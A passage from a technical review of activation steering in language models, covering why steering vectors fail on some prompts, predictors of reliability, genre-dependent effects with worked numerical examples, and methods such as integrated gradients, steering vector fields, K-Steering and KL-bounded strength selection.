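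Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors can favor particular answers, which they call steerability bias. The vectors generally worked better when "Yes" was the desired answer. They also often worked better for either "A" or "B", depending on the dataset. Suppose a vector raises the logit of the desired answer by 0.5 because of the concept, and also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 on every prompt. The logit difference between the desired answer and the other one then rises by 2.5 when "Yes" is desired and falls by 1.5 when "No" is desired. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the average is a gain of 0.5, even though half the prompts move the wrong way.

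The researchers balanced the labels before building the vectors, but this cancels the difference between "Yes" and "No" only if it is the same size in both groups. If the average activation difference is c + 2y when "Yes" is desired and c − y when "No" is, where c is the concept component and y the label component, the combined vector is c + 0.5y. Later layers could also respond more strongly to the steering vector v when "Yes" is the desired answer, even if v has no label component.

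The labels explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Correcting the model's ordinary preference for a label wouldn't help, because the correction adds a constant to the logits and doesn't change the effect of steering.

### Moving a vector to a prompt with different instructions

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the test prompts, such as telling the model that it believes nobody is watching it. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions mostly remained easy to steer with them. The rank correlation between steerability with and without the instructions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors had a weaker effect on average when the instructions were added, particularly for Qwen.

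A vector transferred slightly better between two settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and how well the vector transferred was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This relationship is weak but inconvenient, because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

Datasets that were easier to steer in one of the two models tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation compares dataset averages, so it doesn't imply that the same individual prompts fail in both models.

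### Two predictors of reliability

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that distinguish reliable vectors from unreliable ones. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection, with 250 training pairs and 500 test prompts per dataset. They counted a prompt as anti-steered if adding the vector at α = 1 lowered the logit difference.

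About a third of all prompts were anti-steered, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In a thesis extending the work, Braun reports that steering raised the logit difference by an average of 2.12 to 3.15 in the six most steerable datasets, depending on how the training prompts were written. Even in those datasets, 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts moved the wrong way.

The first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between v and the activation differences of the training pairs. Each difference is the activation with the behaviour minus the activation without it. Differences of (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0), with an agreement of 0.71. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) also average to (1, 0), but their agreement is only 0.32. Both datasets produce the same v, although it describes the pairs in the second much less well.

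The second predictor is how well v separates the two groups of activations. The researchers projected every activation onto the line through the two means and calculated the discriminability index:

d′ = distance between the means / typical standard deviation within a group.

If two groups of activations have means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and a boundary halfway between the means puts about 31% of activations on the wrong side, assuming both groups are normally distributed.

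Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and better separation each correlated with larger average effects, a better steerability rank, and fewer anti-steered prompts. These rank correlations were all statistically significant. The two predictors also correlated with each other.

### Why the correlations don't establish a cause

Braun acknowledges that agreement, separation and successful steering could all result from a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Testing this would require changing the representation and seeing whether steering improved, which Braun considers infeasible at present.

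The correlation with effect size may also arise partly because v was shorter in some datasets than in others. Individual activation differences had similar lengths across datasets, but they cancelled more in some averages. A typical difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Using α = 1 everywhere therefore gave the datasets with low agreement a shorter push. Comparing pushes of equal length would remove this problem. The share of anti-steered prompts is less affected, since shortening a small push doesn't change the sign of its effect.

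The comparison of prompt types is the closest thing to an experiment on agreement between activation differences. The researchers built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, using different combinations of three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Instructions and examples made the activation differences agree more. In most datasets, when prompts had instructions but no answer filled in, vectors built from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from 500 pairs. Yet no prompt type was clearly better at steering, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of test prompts.

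If greater agreement between the differences caused more reliable steering, these vectors should have done better. But every positive prompt in a dataset shared the same instruction, so the differences may have agreed because of its wording rather than the behaviour. The test prompts also all had the same format, which may have favoured vectors trained on prompts in that format.

Vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to work on the same datasets. Their effects on individual prompts matched much less closely, and for some pairs of vectors these effects were negatively correlated. A prompt that one vector fails to steer may therefore respond to another vector for the same behaviour. The two predictors can't identify such prompts because they give each dataset a single score.

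The thesis also reports that trained linear classifiers separated the activations completely, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours linearly, because there were only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always fit any labels, including random ones. A test on held-out activations would be more informative.

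### Alignment with the output projection

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a predictor that needs no training. It applies the logit lens at each layer and counts how often the correct next word ranks first. For example, if "France" ranks first at some layer after "Paris is the capital of", the model already represents the answer there in a form that its output projection can decode.

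Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest score at any layer predicted the largest gain in the target word's probability from steering, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. A less controlled comparison, where concepts differed in number of answers and prompt format, had given a correlation of only 0.18, which wasn't significant.

The correlation is high partly because it includes concepts that the lens couldn't read at all and that steering hardly changed. When Billa kept only concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed at 0.84 or above on three other models.

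The predictor also helps choose the layer. A trained probe identified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at early layers had no effect. In a demonstration on the same model, steering prompts about London towards "Paris" changed the answer at layer 22 but not at layer 13, the middle layer and the conventional choice.

Billa explains these results by treating the rest of the model as approximately linear and applying the output projection directly to v. Like the logit lens, this leaves out the remaining layers, so the predicted change in each logit is the same for every prompt (apart from normalisation). The approximation can be a reasonable way to rank concepts and layers, but it can't explain why a vector works on one prompt and has the opposite effect on another.

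Two concepts didn't fit. For odd and even numbers, the separating direction didn't point towards the word "odd". For gender, the direction did point towards "she", but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a starting probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. However, a logistic curve is close to its steepest at 0.4, and raising the log-odds by 1 from there would add about 0.24 to the probability. Either the vector hardly moved the logits or gains on some prompts cancelled losses on others, and we can't tell which from the average.

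### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* varies the prompt and the concept together, across 150 concepts, 50 general instructions, two kinds of vector and three models with up to 3 billion parameters. A language model labelled each of 1.4 million responses as a success, as lacking the concept, or as no longer answering the prompt coherently. The analysis of success rates excludes pairs of prompt and concept for which the unsteered response already expressed the concept.

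Across all the strengths tried, only 11–23% of steered responses succeeded, depending on the model and method. Steering succeeded less often for formatting, such as using emojis (7–15%), than for discourse features, such as asking a clarifying question (13–30%), or for personas and topics (13–27%). These figures include many strengths that were too weak or too strong, so the success rate at a well-chosen strength would be higher.

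The range of steering strengths that worked depended more on the concept than on the prompt. This doesn't contradict the large differences between prompts in the earlier studies, because the prompts here were all general instructions and each label covered a whole response. A response would be labeled as lacking the concept whether steering slightly reduced the concept or had no effect, so these labels can't be used to detect anti-steering.

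The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the label from the start of a response. They steered the model for a few tokens, ran the same tokens again without the vector, and compared the activations. With difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.80 for familiar concepts and 0.72 for new ones. So the early activations contain information about how the model will respond to steering on a particular prompt. The method still requires steering the model first, and a successful prediction doesn't identify the cause of a failure.

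### Grammar, position and neighbouring words

Small changes within a sentence can also alter a word's effect. In a study of adjectives, Malmqvist (2026) found that an adjective's effect depends on its syntactic role, its position and the other adjectives present. A single average effect per word would hide these differences.

One reason to expect the same direction to act differently across prompts is that the architecture lets an activation include information only about words up to its own position. The activation at "cold" can include information about "soup" in "the soup is cold", but not in "the cold soup", where "soup" comes later. Adding the same vector at "cold" therefore changes a different activation in each sentence and affects different later words. The grammatical role and position of "cold" both differ between the two sentences, so comparing them wouldn't separate the effects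 of each.

We need four versions of a sentence to measure an interaction between two adjectives. Suppose a model's score for a favourable review is 0 with neither adjective, 1 with "cheap", 1 with "light" and 0.5 with both. If the effects added up, the score with both would be 2, so the interaction is −1.5. Adding "light" raises the score by 1 on its own but lowers it by 0.5 when "cheap" is present. The average effect of "light" over the two contexts is 0.25, which is wrong for both.

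The same design works for a steering vector. The user adds the same vector at the same strength and position in two prompts that differ by one neighbouring word, then measures how g·v and the actual effect change between them. If the two change together, the first-order estimate accounts for the interaction on each prompt, even though the value of g·v differs between prompts.

### Four rival explanations

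A vector that works on average can fail on a particular prompt for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply to the same vector.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The concept has no single direction | A vector built for this kind of prompt works where the general one fails | Low agreement goes with unreliable steering, but only across datasets |
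| The direction is right, but later layers use it differently here | The prompt's own activation difference matches v, and pushing along either one fails | Tan and colleagues' negative slopes fit this, but also fit a wrong direction |
| The training data were noisy | Adding or correcting training pairs changes v and removes the failures | More pairs hardly change v, but systematic faults could remain |
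| The prompt already expresses the concept | The unsteered score is high, and steering adds little | This can explain a small gain, but not a reversal in logits |

The fourth explanation, that the probability is already near its ceiling, is the easiest to test. If an answer already has a probability of 0.99, raising its log-odds by 1 adds only 0.006 to the probability. The logit difference still rises by 1, so the ceiling can't explain the anti-steering that Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues measured. Later layers may also respond less when the concept is already strong, but that would weaken the effect rather than reverse it.

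Random noise is also unlikely to be the cause in these datasets. In Braun's thesis, vectors computed from 150 pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those computed from 500. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, so the similarity is somewhat higher than it would be with fresh data. A consistent fault in the data is harder to rule out. Braun concludes that better training data probably can't fix the unreliability, because all seven prompt types gave similar results. But all seven used the same underlying questions, so ambiguous questions or wrong labels would have affected every vector.

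The first two explanations are harder to tell apart. For a small push, every anti-steered prompt has a negative g·v by definition, so a negative value could mean either that v is the wrong direction for this prompt or that the model uses the right direction differently. To find out which, the user can write one version of the prompt that expresses the concept and one that doesn't, and take the difference d between their activations. The user can then push the prompt along d, scaled to the length of v, and compare the effect with that of v.

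Suppose v = (1, 0), and two prompts both have g·v = −0.5:

- In the first, g = (−0.5, 1) and d = (0.2, 1). The product g·d is 0.9, so the prompt's own direction works and the general one doesn't. This supports the explanation that the concept has no single direction, provided that cleaner training data don't bring v closer to d.
- In the second, g = (−0.5, 0.1) and d = (1, 0.1). Here d points almost the same way as v, and g·d is −0.49. The prompt represents the concept along the usual direction, but later layers turn a push along it into the opposite effect.

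The two versions should differ as little as possible apart from the concept, and the user should record d at the position that receives the push. Otherwise d may mostly contain the difference between two answer labels. The user also needs to run both pushes, because g·v and g·d are only first-order estimates.

Published results don't show which case is more common. Braun attributes the unreliability to the first case, arguing that one constant vector is too simple for many behaviours. The low agreement in the least steerable datasets supports this, but agreement measures only where activations lie, not how later layers use them. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to look at the prompts where steering fails and compare v with each prompt's own activation difference.

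## Comparing the effect in legal, medical and poetic text

In a contract, to discharge someone usually means to release them from a debt or duty. In a hospital it means to send a patient home, and in a poem a cloud might discharge its rain. A model has to infer the meaning from the surrounding text, so steering towards "discharge" may have different effects in each genre. But the effect also varies between prompts within a genre, and genres differ in many other ways, such as sentence length and how often they use the word. We have to rule out these other explanations before attributing a difference to genre.

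### Setting up the comparison

The steering vector, layer and strength stay the same in every genre, and so does the target. A suitable target is the logit of "discharge" minus the logit of a rival that fits all three genres, such as "release". The texts should be as alike as possible apart from genre, as in this constructed set:

| Genre | Opening | Possible continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Payment of the full sum will | discharge the debt |
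| Medical | The doctors on the ward will | discharge the patient |
| Poetic | The clouds above the hill will | discharge their rain |

All three openings have six words and end in "will", so a push at the last word is applied at the same word position in each. Tokenizers may split the words differently, so the user should count tokens. Matching the openings' length matters most when the code adds v at every position. Recording the norm of h is also useful, because the effect of a push depends on it.

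The logits of related words can show which sense of "discharge" the push promotes, which the logit of "discharge" alone can't. "Settle" fits the legal sense, "treat" the medical one and "pour" the poetic one. If a push also makes "settle" more likely in the medical opening, it is probably promoting the legal sense along with the word.

As Braun notes, steering vectors often generalise poorly even to slightly reworded prompts, so one opening per genre is not enough. The full test has four steps:

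1. Collect about 100 openings per genre, each from a different document, and match them for length, position and the baseline probability of "discharge".
2. Calculate the gradient g of the target separately on each opening, and take g·v.
3. Compare the variation in g·v between genres with the variation within each genre.
4. Run the model with and without the push on a sample from each genre, at a tiny strength and at the strength intended for use.

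Poems also differ from contracts in layout. Removing the line breaks from the poems and adding them to the contracts would show how much of the difference in effect comes from layout. The source of v matters too, because a vector built from medical texts may work best on medical texts.

### A difference caused by the baseline

Suppose a push raises the logit of "discharge" by 1 in every genre and leaves all other logits unchanged. The word starts out fairly likely in the legal text, less likely in the medical text and very unlikely in the poem.

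| Genre | Probability before | Probability after | Gain | After divided by before | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.30 | 0.538 | 0.238 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Medical | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Poetic | 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.0017 | 2.7 | 1 |

The gain in probability is about 140 times as large in the legal text as in the poem. If we instead divide the new probability by the old one, the order reverses and the poem shows the largest effect. The push changed the logits in the same way in all three texts, so the apparent genre effect comes entirely from their different baseline probabilities.

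The gradient of the probability has the same problem, with slopes of 0.21 for the legal text, 0.048 for the medical text and 0.001 for the poem. The gain in probability measures how much more often the model will write the word, but it is not evidence that later layers use v differently in the three genres.

Matching the texts for baseline probability removes this difference, but the result may not apply to other poems. A poem in which "discharge" already has a probability of 0.05 is unusual, perhaps one about war or illness. It is safer to compare log-odds or logit differences on all the texts, then check whether the matched texts give a similar answer.

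### A difference in sign

In a second constructed example, the logit difference between "discharge" and "release" changes linearly with α, with a slope of 2.0 in legal text, 0.5 in medical text and −0.4 in poetry. The average slope is 0.7. The table shows the result at α = 2.

| Genre | Slope | Actual change | Change predicted from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Medical | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
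| Poetic | −0.4 | −0.8 | 1.4 |

The average has the wrong sign for poetry and is almost three times too small for legal text. Curvature doesn't cause these errors, because the gradient from each genre exactly predicts the effect in that genre. The baseline can't explain them either, because the target is a logit difference.

Genre explains the slopes better when they vary less within each genre. The variance between the three genre averages is 0.98. Genre therefore accounts for 92% of the total variance if the slopes within each genre have a standard deviation of 0.3 (a variance of 0.09), but only 20% if the standard deviation is 2. In that second case, if the slopes also follow a bell curve, 42% of poems would have a positive slope even though the average for poetry is negative.

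The spread also determines how many texts the test needs. With a standard deviation of 2 and 20 poems, the standard error of the average is 0.45, which is larger in size than the effect (−0.4). With 100 poems it falls to 0.2. To check whether the differences between genres could be due to chance, the user can shuffle the genre labels many times and count how often the shuffled averages differ as much as the real ones. Extracts from the same contract or poet should share a label in every shuffle, because they are not independent.

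The model may also be more sensitive to all steering vectors in one genre than in another. Suppose that vectors for unrelated concepts typically change the same logit difference by 1.0 per unit of α in legal text, 0.25 in medical text and 0.5 in poetry. Dividing this vector's slopes of 2, 0.5 and −0.4 by these values gives 2, 2 and −0.8. The difference between legal and medical text then reflects the model's general sensitivity, and only poetry responds differently to this particular direction.

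The last step, running the intervention, shows whether the slopes still predict the effect at the strength the user wants. If the measured change in poetry were +0.5 at α = 2 instead of −0.8, the negative slope would describe the effect only at small α. The user would then have to examine the curvature in poetry as well as the difference between genres.

### What published studies have compared

A limited search of preprints found no study that applies the same steering direction to legal, medical and poetic text and compares the effects. The search did not include a separate search for work on verse. The closest studies compare other kinds of text or change several things at once.

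Ostrow and colleagues come closest to this comparison in their choice of texts. Their 96 texts, from 16 sources, included six poems and six contract clauses but no medical writing. They calculated Jacobians at eight positions in the first 57 tokens of each text, but they pooled all the sources and didn't report results by genre.

The plots of singular values and singular vectors can't show whether the effect reverses between genres, because a Jacobian and its exact negative look identical in them, even though they produce opposite responses to the same perturbation. Multiplying each Jacobian by v and grouping the results by source would show a reversal, but six texts per source are too few to estimate the variation within a genre.

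Research on cultural values provides some evidence of opposite effects. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on two-choice dilemmas about family, work and the law. They based the dilemmas on questions from the World Values Survey and built difference-of-means vectors for two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values.

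The researchers tested vectors derived from each kind of dilemma on every kind to study the role of setting. In Qwen, the shifts in workplace and legal dilemmas went in opposite directions and partly cancelled in the overall average. The shifts in Llama were more stable. In Gemma, steering along the survival axis also moved answers a long way along the other axis, especially in legal dilemmas. They conclude that the setting can change which values a model draws on even when the steering direction stays the same.

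Dang and colleagues score each model by the average probability of an answer, so different baseline probabilities may explain some differences in effect size. They can't explain opposite signs, because raising an answer's log-odds always raises its probability. The side effects also depended on the setting. In Llama, the unintended shift was 0.52 times the size of the intended one in legal dilemmas and 0.81 times in workplace ones, but this ratio can rise because the unintended shift grows or because the intended one shrinks. The legal dilemmas were short everyday scenarios written by another language model, so the results may not carry over to contracts or court judgments.

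Broad properties such as sentiment seem to carry over between sources more easily. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models' summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using vectors built from 100 separate text pairs per property. Steering effectively controlled sentiment and readability for all three sources. But they asked for one sentence about a chat, three about a news article and ten about a paper, so summary length changed along with the source. Averages can also hide summaries that moved the wrong way.

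In one experiment on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, Braun and colleagues applied no steering wherever the activation already lay beyond the average positive example. This weakened the effect on readability by 0.41 for papers, 0.25 for chats and 0.18 for news. The reported spread for each source was 0.2 to 0.3, about as large as the differences between sources.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found less reliable transfer. They built vectors for 36 style traits from answers to general questions, then used them to steer summaries and emails in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Vectors for second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while the vector for tweet style had a much stronger effect on the new task. But the researchers used a different judge and scale for the new tasks,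 and each trait had its own source of text, so we can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of the judge and the source.

Even on the general questions in the same study, rhyme was among the ten least steerable traits in both models, while formal tone was among the ten most steerable. Subbiah and colleagues point out that rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, whereas the most steerable traits affect a whole text. A constant push at every token may therefore suit formality better than rhyme. But this test measured whether steering can make an answer rhyme, not how it affects a text that is already a poem.

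In a related case, *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that a vector for analogies made a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model use more analogies on creative-writing prompts that don't invite them, with no loss of fluency. The answers also grew from 49 to 57 tokens on average, so the extra length may explain some of the increase.

### How the averaging corpus shapes a direction

Murphy and Brostow describe a J-lens vector as the steepest first-order direction across contexts. The vector is averaged over the texts in a corpus, so it may be far from the steepest direction in a genre that the corpus barely covers.

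Suppose the gradient of the logit for "discharge" is (1, 0) in ordinary text and (0, 1) in medical text, and 10% of the corpus is medical. The average gradient is then (0.9, 0.1). A steering vector of length 1 in that direction raises the logit by 0.99 in ordinary text but by only 0.11 in medical text. In medical text, a vector of the same length along (0, 1) would raise it by 1.

The mix of texts also affects predictions for a fixed vector. With slopes of 2.0 for legal text, 0.5 for medical text and −0.4 for poetry, the predicted increase for a corpus with equal shares of the three genres is 0.7 per unit of α. If legal and medical texts remain equally common, the prediction becomes negative only when poems make up more than about 76% of the corpus, and its sign is then wrong for both legal and medical texts.

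Ostrow and colleagues' theory splits the response to a push into a part that all texts share and a part specific to each context. Averaging over a mixed corpus cancels the specific parts if they differ enough between texts. Suppose that a corpus contains 16 equally common genres, that all texts in a genre have the same specific response, and that these responses are at right angles to each other. The average then keeps only a sixteenth of the response specific to legal text. A corpus of contracts alone would keep all of it, but the user couldn't tell it apart from the response that all texts share. Ostrow and colleagues also suggest looking for directions with the lowest context coherence, which would reveal effects that an ordinary average hides.

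Small general corpora may contain no specialised text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted a J-lens for Qwen3-8B on 24 generic texts of step-by-step reasoning, each cut to at most 128 tokens. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) used 100 passages of about 110 words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If 2% of the texts in a source are legal, a random sample of 24 has a 62% chance of including none, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 legal texts.

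The choice of corpus also matters for directions built from activations, because the user has to subtract an average over some set of texts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues showed this with fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023). They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over each genre and used the logit lens to find the words closest to each average. The top five words were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average over a sample of training text, the top words became "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports.

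Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first half of a story and steered the model towards another genre. In all three experiments, words from the new genre became more common and words from the original genre less common. This shows that a vector can change a story's genre, but finding out how the original genre affects the vector's strength would require comparing the same vector across several starting genres.

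A steering vector meant to capture another property can also carry genre if the wrong baseline is subtracted. Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes urgency and the second encodes medicine. Urgent medical notes average (1, 4), ordinary medical notes (0, 4) and general text (0, 0). Subtracting the general-text average from the urgent-note average gives (1, 4), so applying this vector to a poem adds four times as much medicine as urgency. If the average of ordinary medical notes is subtracted instead, the vector is (1, 0) and adds only urgency.

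Using only medical data doesn't guarantee a medical direction either. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) examined vectors for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, in Qwen2.5-7B. The difference of means was linked to concepts from unrelated topics. When the paper's method split the steering into several vectors, almost all the linked concepts were medical, such as drug dosing or chronic disease. The paper acknowledges that its method first filters the candidate vectors, which may itself make the remaining ones more consistent.

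## Choosing a remedy when the estimate fails

When an estimate fails, the prediction may be inaccurate, the vector may be wrong for the text, or the push may be too strong, and each problem needs a different remedy. For example, if the gradient correctly predicts that a push will lower the target's logit, a more accurate method will also predict a decrease.

| What went wrong | Remedy | Added cost | What it leaves unsolved |
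|---|---|---|---|
| Only the softmax curves | Predict a logit difference | None | Curvature in the layers |
| The gradient changes along the push | Average it along the path, or run the push | Several gradients, or one forward pass | A vector that points the wrong way |
| The useful direction differs between activations | Recalculate the direction as the model runs | Training a small network | Curvature in later layers |
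| The push disturbs unrelated predictions | Limit the KL divergence | One forward pass per text for each strength tried | A vector that has little effect at a safe strength |

Earlier sections covered narrower fixes, such as applying the AtP* corrections for single components, removing high-curvature components from v, and computing gradients separately for each genre.

### Averaging the gradient along the push

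The first-order estimate uses only the gradient at the starting activation. Integrated gradients, a method developed to explain which inputs drive a network's output, averages the gradient over the straight path from h to h + αv:

F(h + αv) − F(h) = α ∫₀¹ ∇F(h + sαv)·v ds.

Here s runs from 0 (no push) to 1 (the full push). If F is smooth along the path, the equation is exact, because adding up a function's slope gives its total change.

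The earlier probability σ(−3 + α) rises from 0.047 at α = 0 to 0.953 at α = 6. Integrating its slope between these strengths gives the true change, σ(3) − σ(−3), which is 0.905 using unrounded endpoints. The first-order estimate is only 0.271.

For a real model, the user has to approximate the integral with a sum. They divide the path into equal steps, compute the gradient g at the midpoint of each, and multiply the average of g·v by α.

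| Gradients used | Estimated change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the start | 0.271 | −70% |
| One, at the midpoint | 1.500 | +66% |
| Two | 0.895 | −1% |
| Four | 0.912 | +1% |
| Six | 0.909 | +0.4% |

Two gradients are enough here because the curve is gentle. Suppose instead that the log-odds rise by 10 per unit of α, from −30 at α = 0 to 30 at α = 6. The probability then rises by almost exactly 1, with nearly all of the rise close to α = 3. Two gradients, at α = 1.5 and α = 4.5, give an estimate of about 0.00002 because the curve is almost flat at both points. Three gradients give an estimate of 5 because one is taken at α = 3, where the curve is steepest. The user should therefore keep adding gradients until the estimate settles.

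The same method helps with saturated attention. In the earlier example, a patch reduced an attention weight by 0.88, but the first-order estimate of the change was −0.003. Using five gradients along the path gives an estimate of −0.89.

To find the effect of a single push αv, running the model at h + αv is usually better than using integrated gradients. It gives the exact effect with one forward pass beyond the unsteered run. Integrated gradients with five gradients takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes, because each gradient needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute.

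Integrated gradients is more useful for dividing a known effect among components such as token positions or entries of v. The share of entry i is αvᵢ times the average of ∂F/∂hᵢ along the path, and the shares add up to the total change. In the earlier attention example, pushing two positions together raised a product from 1 to 4, so each position gets a share of 1.5. Pushing either position alone would raise the product by 1, and removing one of the two pushes would lower it by 2, so the shares don't predict what either push would do separately.

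### Recalculating the direction as the activation moves

A better estimate for a fixed vector doesn't help if the vector suits some prompts and harms others. Steering vector fields, which Li, Li and Huang introduced in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (2026), replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the current activation. The method has four steps:

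1. Record last-token activations for questions followed by a response that shows the behaviour, and for the same questions followed by a response that doesn't.
2. Train a small network f to give the first group positive scores and the second group negative ones.
3. While the language model runs, calculate ∇f(h) at the current activation and add α∇f(h).
4. Recalculate the gradient as the model writes, at every token or every few tokens.

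If f were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so the method would add a fixed vector. With a nonlinear f, the direction can reverse from one prompt to another. In the earlier film example, where x measures how favourable an adjective is, suppose h also has an entry n that is 1 in "The film was" and −1 in "The film was not". If the scorer learns f = xn, the derivative of f with respect to x is n, so the method increases x in the first prompt and decreases it in the second.

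The gradient comes from the small network, so computing it needs no backward pass through the language model. But it isn't a first-order estimate of the language model's output, and later layers may still respond unexpectedly.

Li and colleagues also coordinate several layers, steering four at once. They first compress activations from ten layers into a shared 64-entry space, adjust for differences between layers, and train one scorer for all of them. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven behaviours from the collection of two-choice questions Tan and colleagues used. We calculated the two middle rows for local directions by averaging the results across behaviours.

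| Method | Accuracy in choosing the target answer | Prompts where the logit difference moved the right way |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0% | – |
| Difference of means, one layer | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means, several layers | 64.3% | 54.4% |
| Local direction, one layer | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Local directions, several layers trained separately | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| Full method, with coordinated layers | 87.2% | 82.2% |

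At a single layer, the local direction is 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the difference of means. Most of the remaining gain comes from coordinating the layers, so the full method's overall gain is only partly evidence that the direction needs to vary with context. On narcissism, the local direction had no effect at a single layer, while the full method reached 90.2%.

Replacing f with a linear scorer reduced accuracy to 51.0% on three of the behaviours. This is weaker evidence for nonlinearity than it seems, because the ordinary difference of means averages 65.0% on the same three. A linear scorer's weights may make a poor steering vector, as probe weights did on AxBench.

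In open-ended answers, which a language model rated from 1 to 4, the full method lost almost all its advantage over the best fixed vector. It scored 2.86 overall, compared with 2.82 for a fixed vector trained on preferences and 2.23 for the difference of means. However, when used to steer towards wealth-seeking, the trained vector added talk of wealth to 24% of answers to unrelated questions, while the vector field added it to none.

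Steering seems to work better when the direction is recalculated frequently. The wealth-seeking score was 1.58 without steering and 2.26 with a new direction at every token. Reusing each direction for four tokens reduced the score to 1.90, losing about half of the gain.

K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, uses a similar idea for several attributes at once, such as a casual tone and a concise one. A classifier with two hidden layers gives an activation one score per attribute. The loss L is the average score of the unwanted attributes minus the average score of the wanted ones, and each step updates the activation by

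hₖ₊₁ = hₖ − αₖ∇L(hₖ).

The step size αₖ shrinks over time, and each gradient is computed at the activation the previous step produced. Recomputing the gradient helps when the concept follows a curve. Suppose an activation at (1, 0) should move a quarter of the way around a circle to (0, 1). A single step of length 1.57 in the circle's initial direction ends at (1, 1.57), 1.15 from the target. Ten steps of length 0.157, each following the circle's direction at the current point, end near (0.10, 1.11), 0.15 from the target.

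The main K-Steering results use one step at one layer, so they don't test repeated steps. With a single target tone on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, K-Steering raised a final-layer classifier's probability for the tone by 0.37, compared with 0.11 for a difference of means. With two tones on Mistral-7B, K-Steering did worse, raising the probability by 0.09 compared with 0.12 for the difference of means, although Oozeer and colleagues describe it as better in every comparison apart from one tie.

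The final-layer classifier has the same design as the one that supplies the K-Steering directions, so its scores may favour that method. Oozeer and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge the text for the 15 combinations where the classifier's scores differed most between methods. The language model's judgments and the classifier's scores favoured the same method in only 10 of them.

In a test on six pairs of debate styles in Llama-3.2-3B, the best settings with several steps averaged 0.73 on a combined score for steering and coherence. A single step, with a wider choice of strengths, averaged 0.75, and a difference-of-means vector added at all layers averaged 0.78. Performance improved with more steps when the steps were small, but large steps quickly made the text incoherent. There is therefore little evidence yet that several steps beat one well-chosen step, and searching over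 both step size and number of steps took a lot of compute.

### Using KL divergence to set the strength

A steering vector can produce the intended word and still disturb the model's other predictions. The KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering measures this disturbance. Its gradient is zero at zero steering, so a first-order estimate can't be used to limit the disturbance, but the second-order term can.

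Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, derive this term for a push just before the unembedding, where the logits respond linearly. Let δᵢ be the change in the logit of token i. Once a fraction τ of the push is in place, the divergence grows at the rate

τ × Var(δ),

where the variance weights each token by its probability at that point. The rate is zero at τ = 0, which is why there is no first-order term. If the variance stays about the same, adding up the rate from τ = 0 to τ = 1 gives ½Var(δ). For a push αv and a maximum divergence ε, this gives

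KL ≈ ½α² Var(Wv) and α ≈ √(2ε / Var(Wv)),

where W is the unembedding matrix. At an earlier layer, the user can replace Wv with Jv, which takes one forward-mode product.

In the three-word example, the variance is 0.42, so the formula gives α = 0.22 for a divergence limit of 0.01. The exact divergence at that strength is 0.011. At α = 1 the formula gives a divergence of 0.21, but the exact value is 0.31, because the push makes the three words more evenly likely and so increases the variance. The formula is therefore a good starting point for small limits, but the user still has to measure the result.

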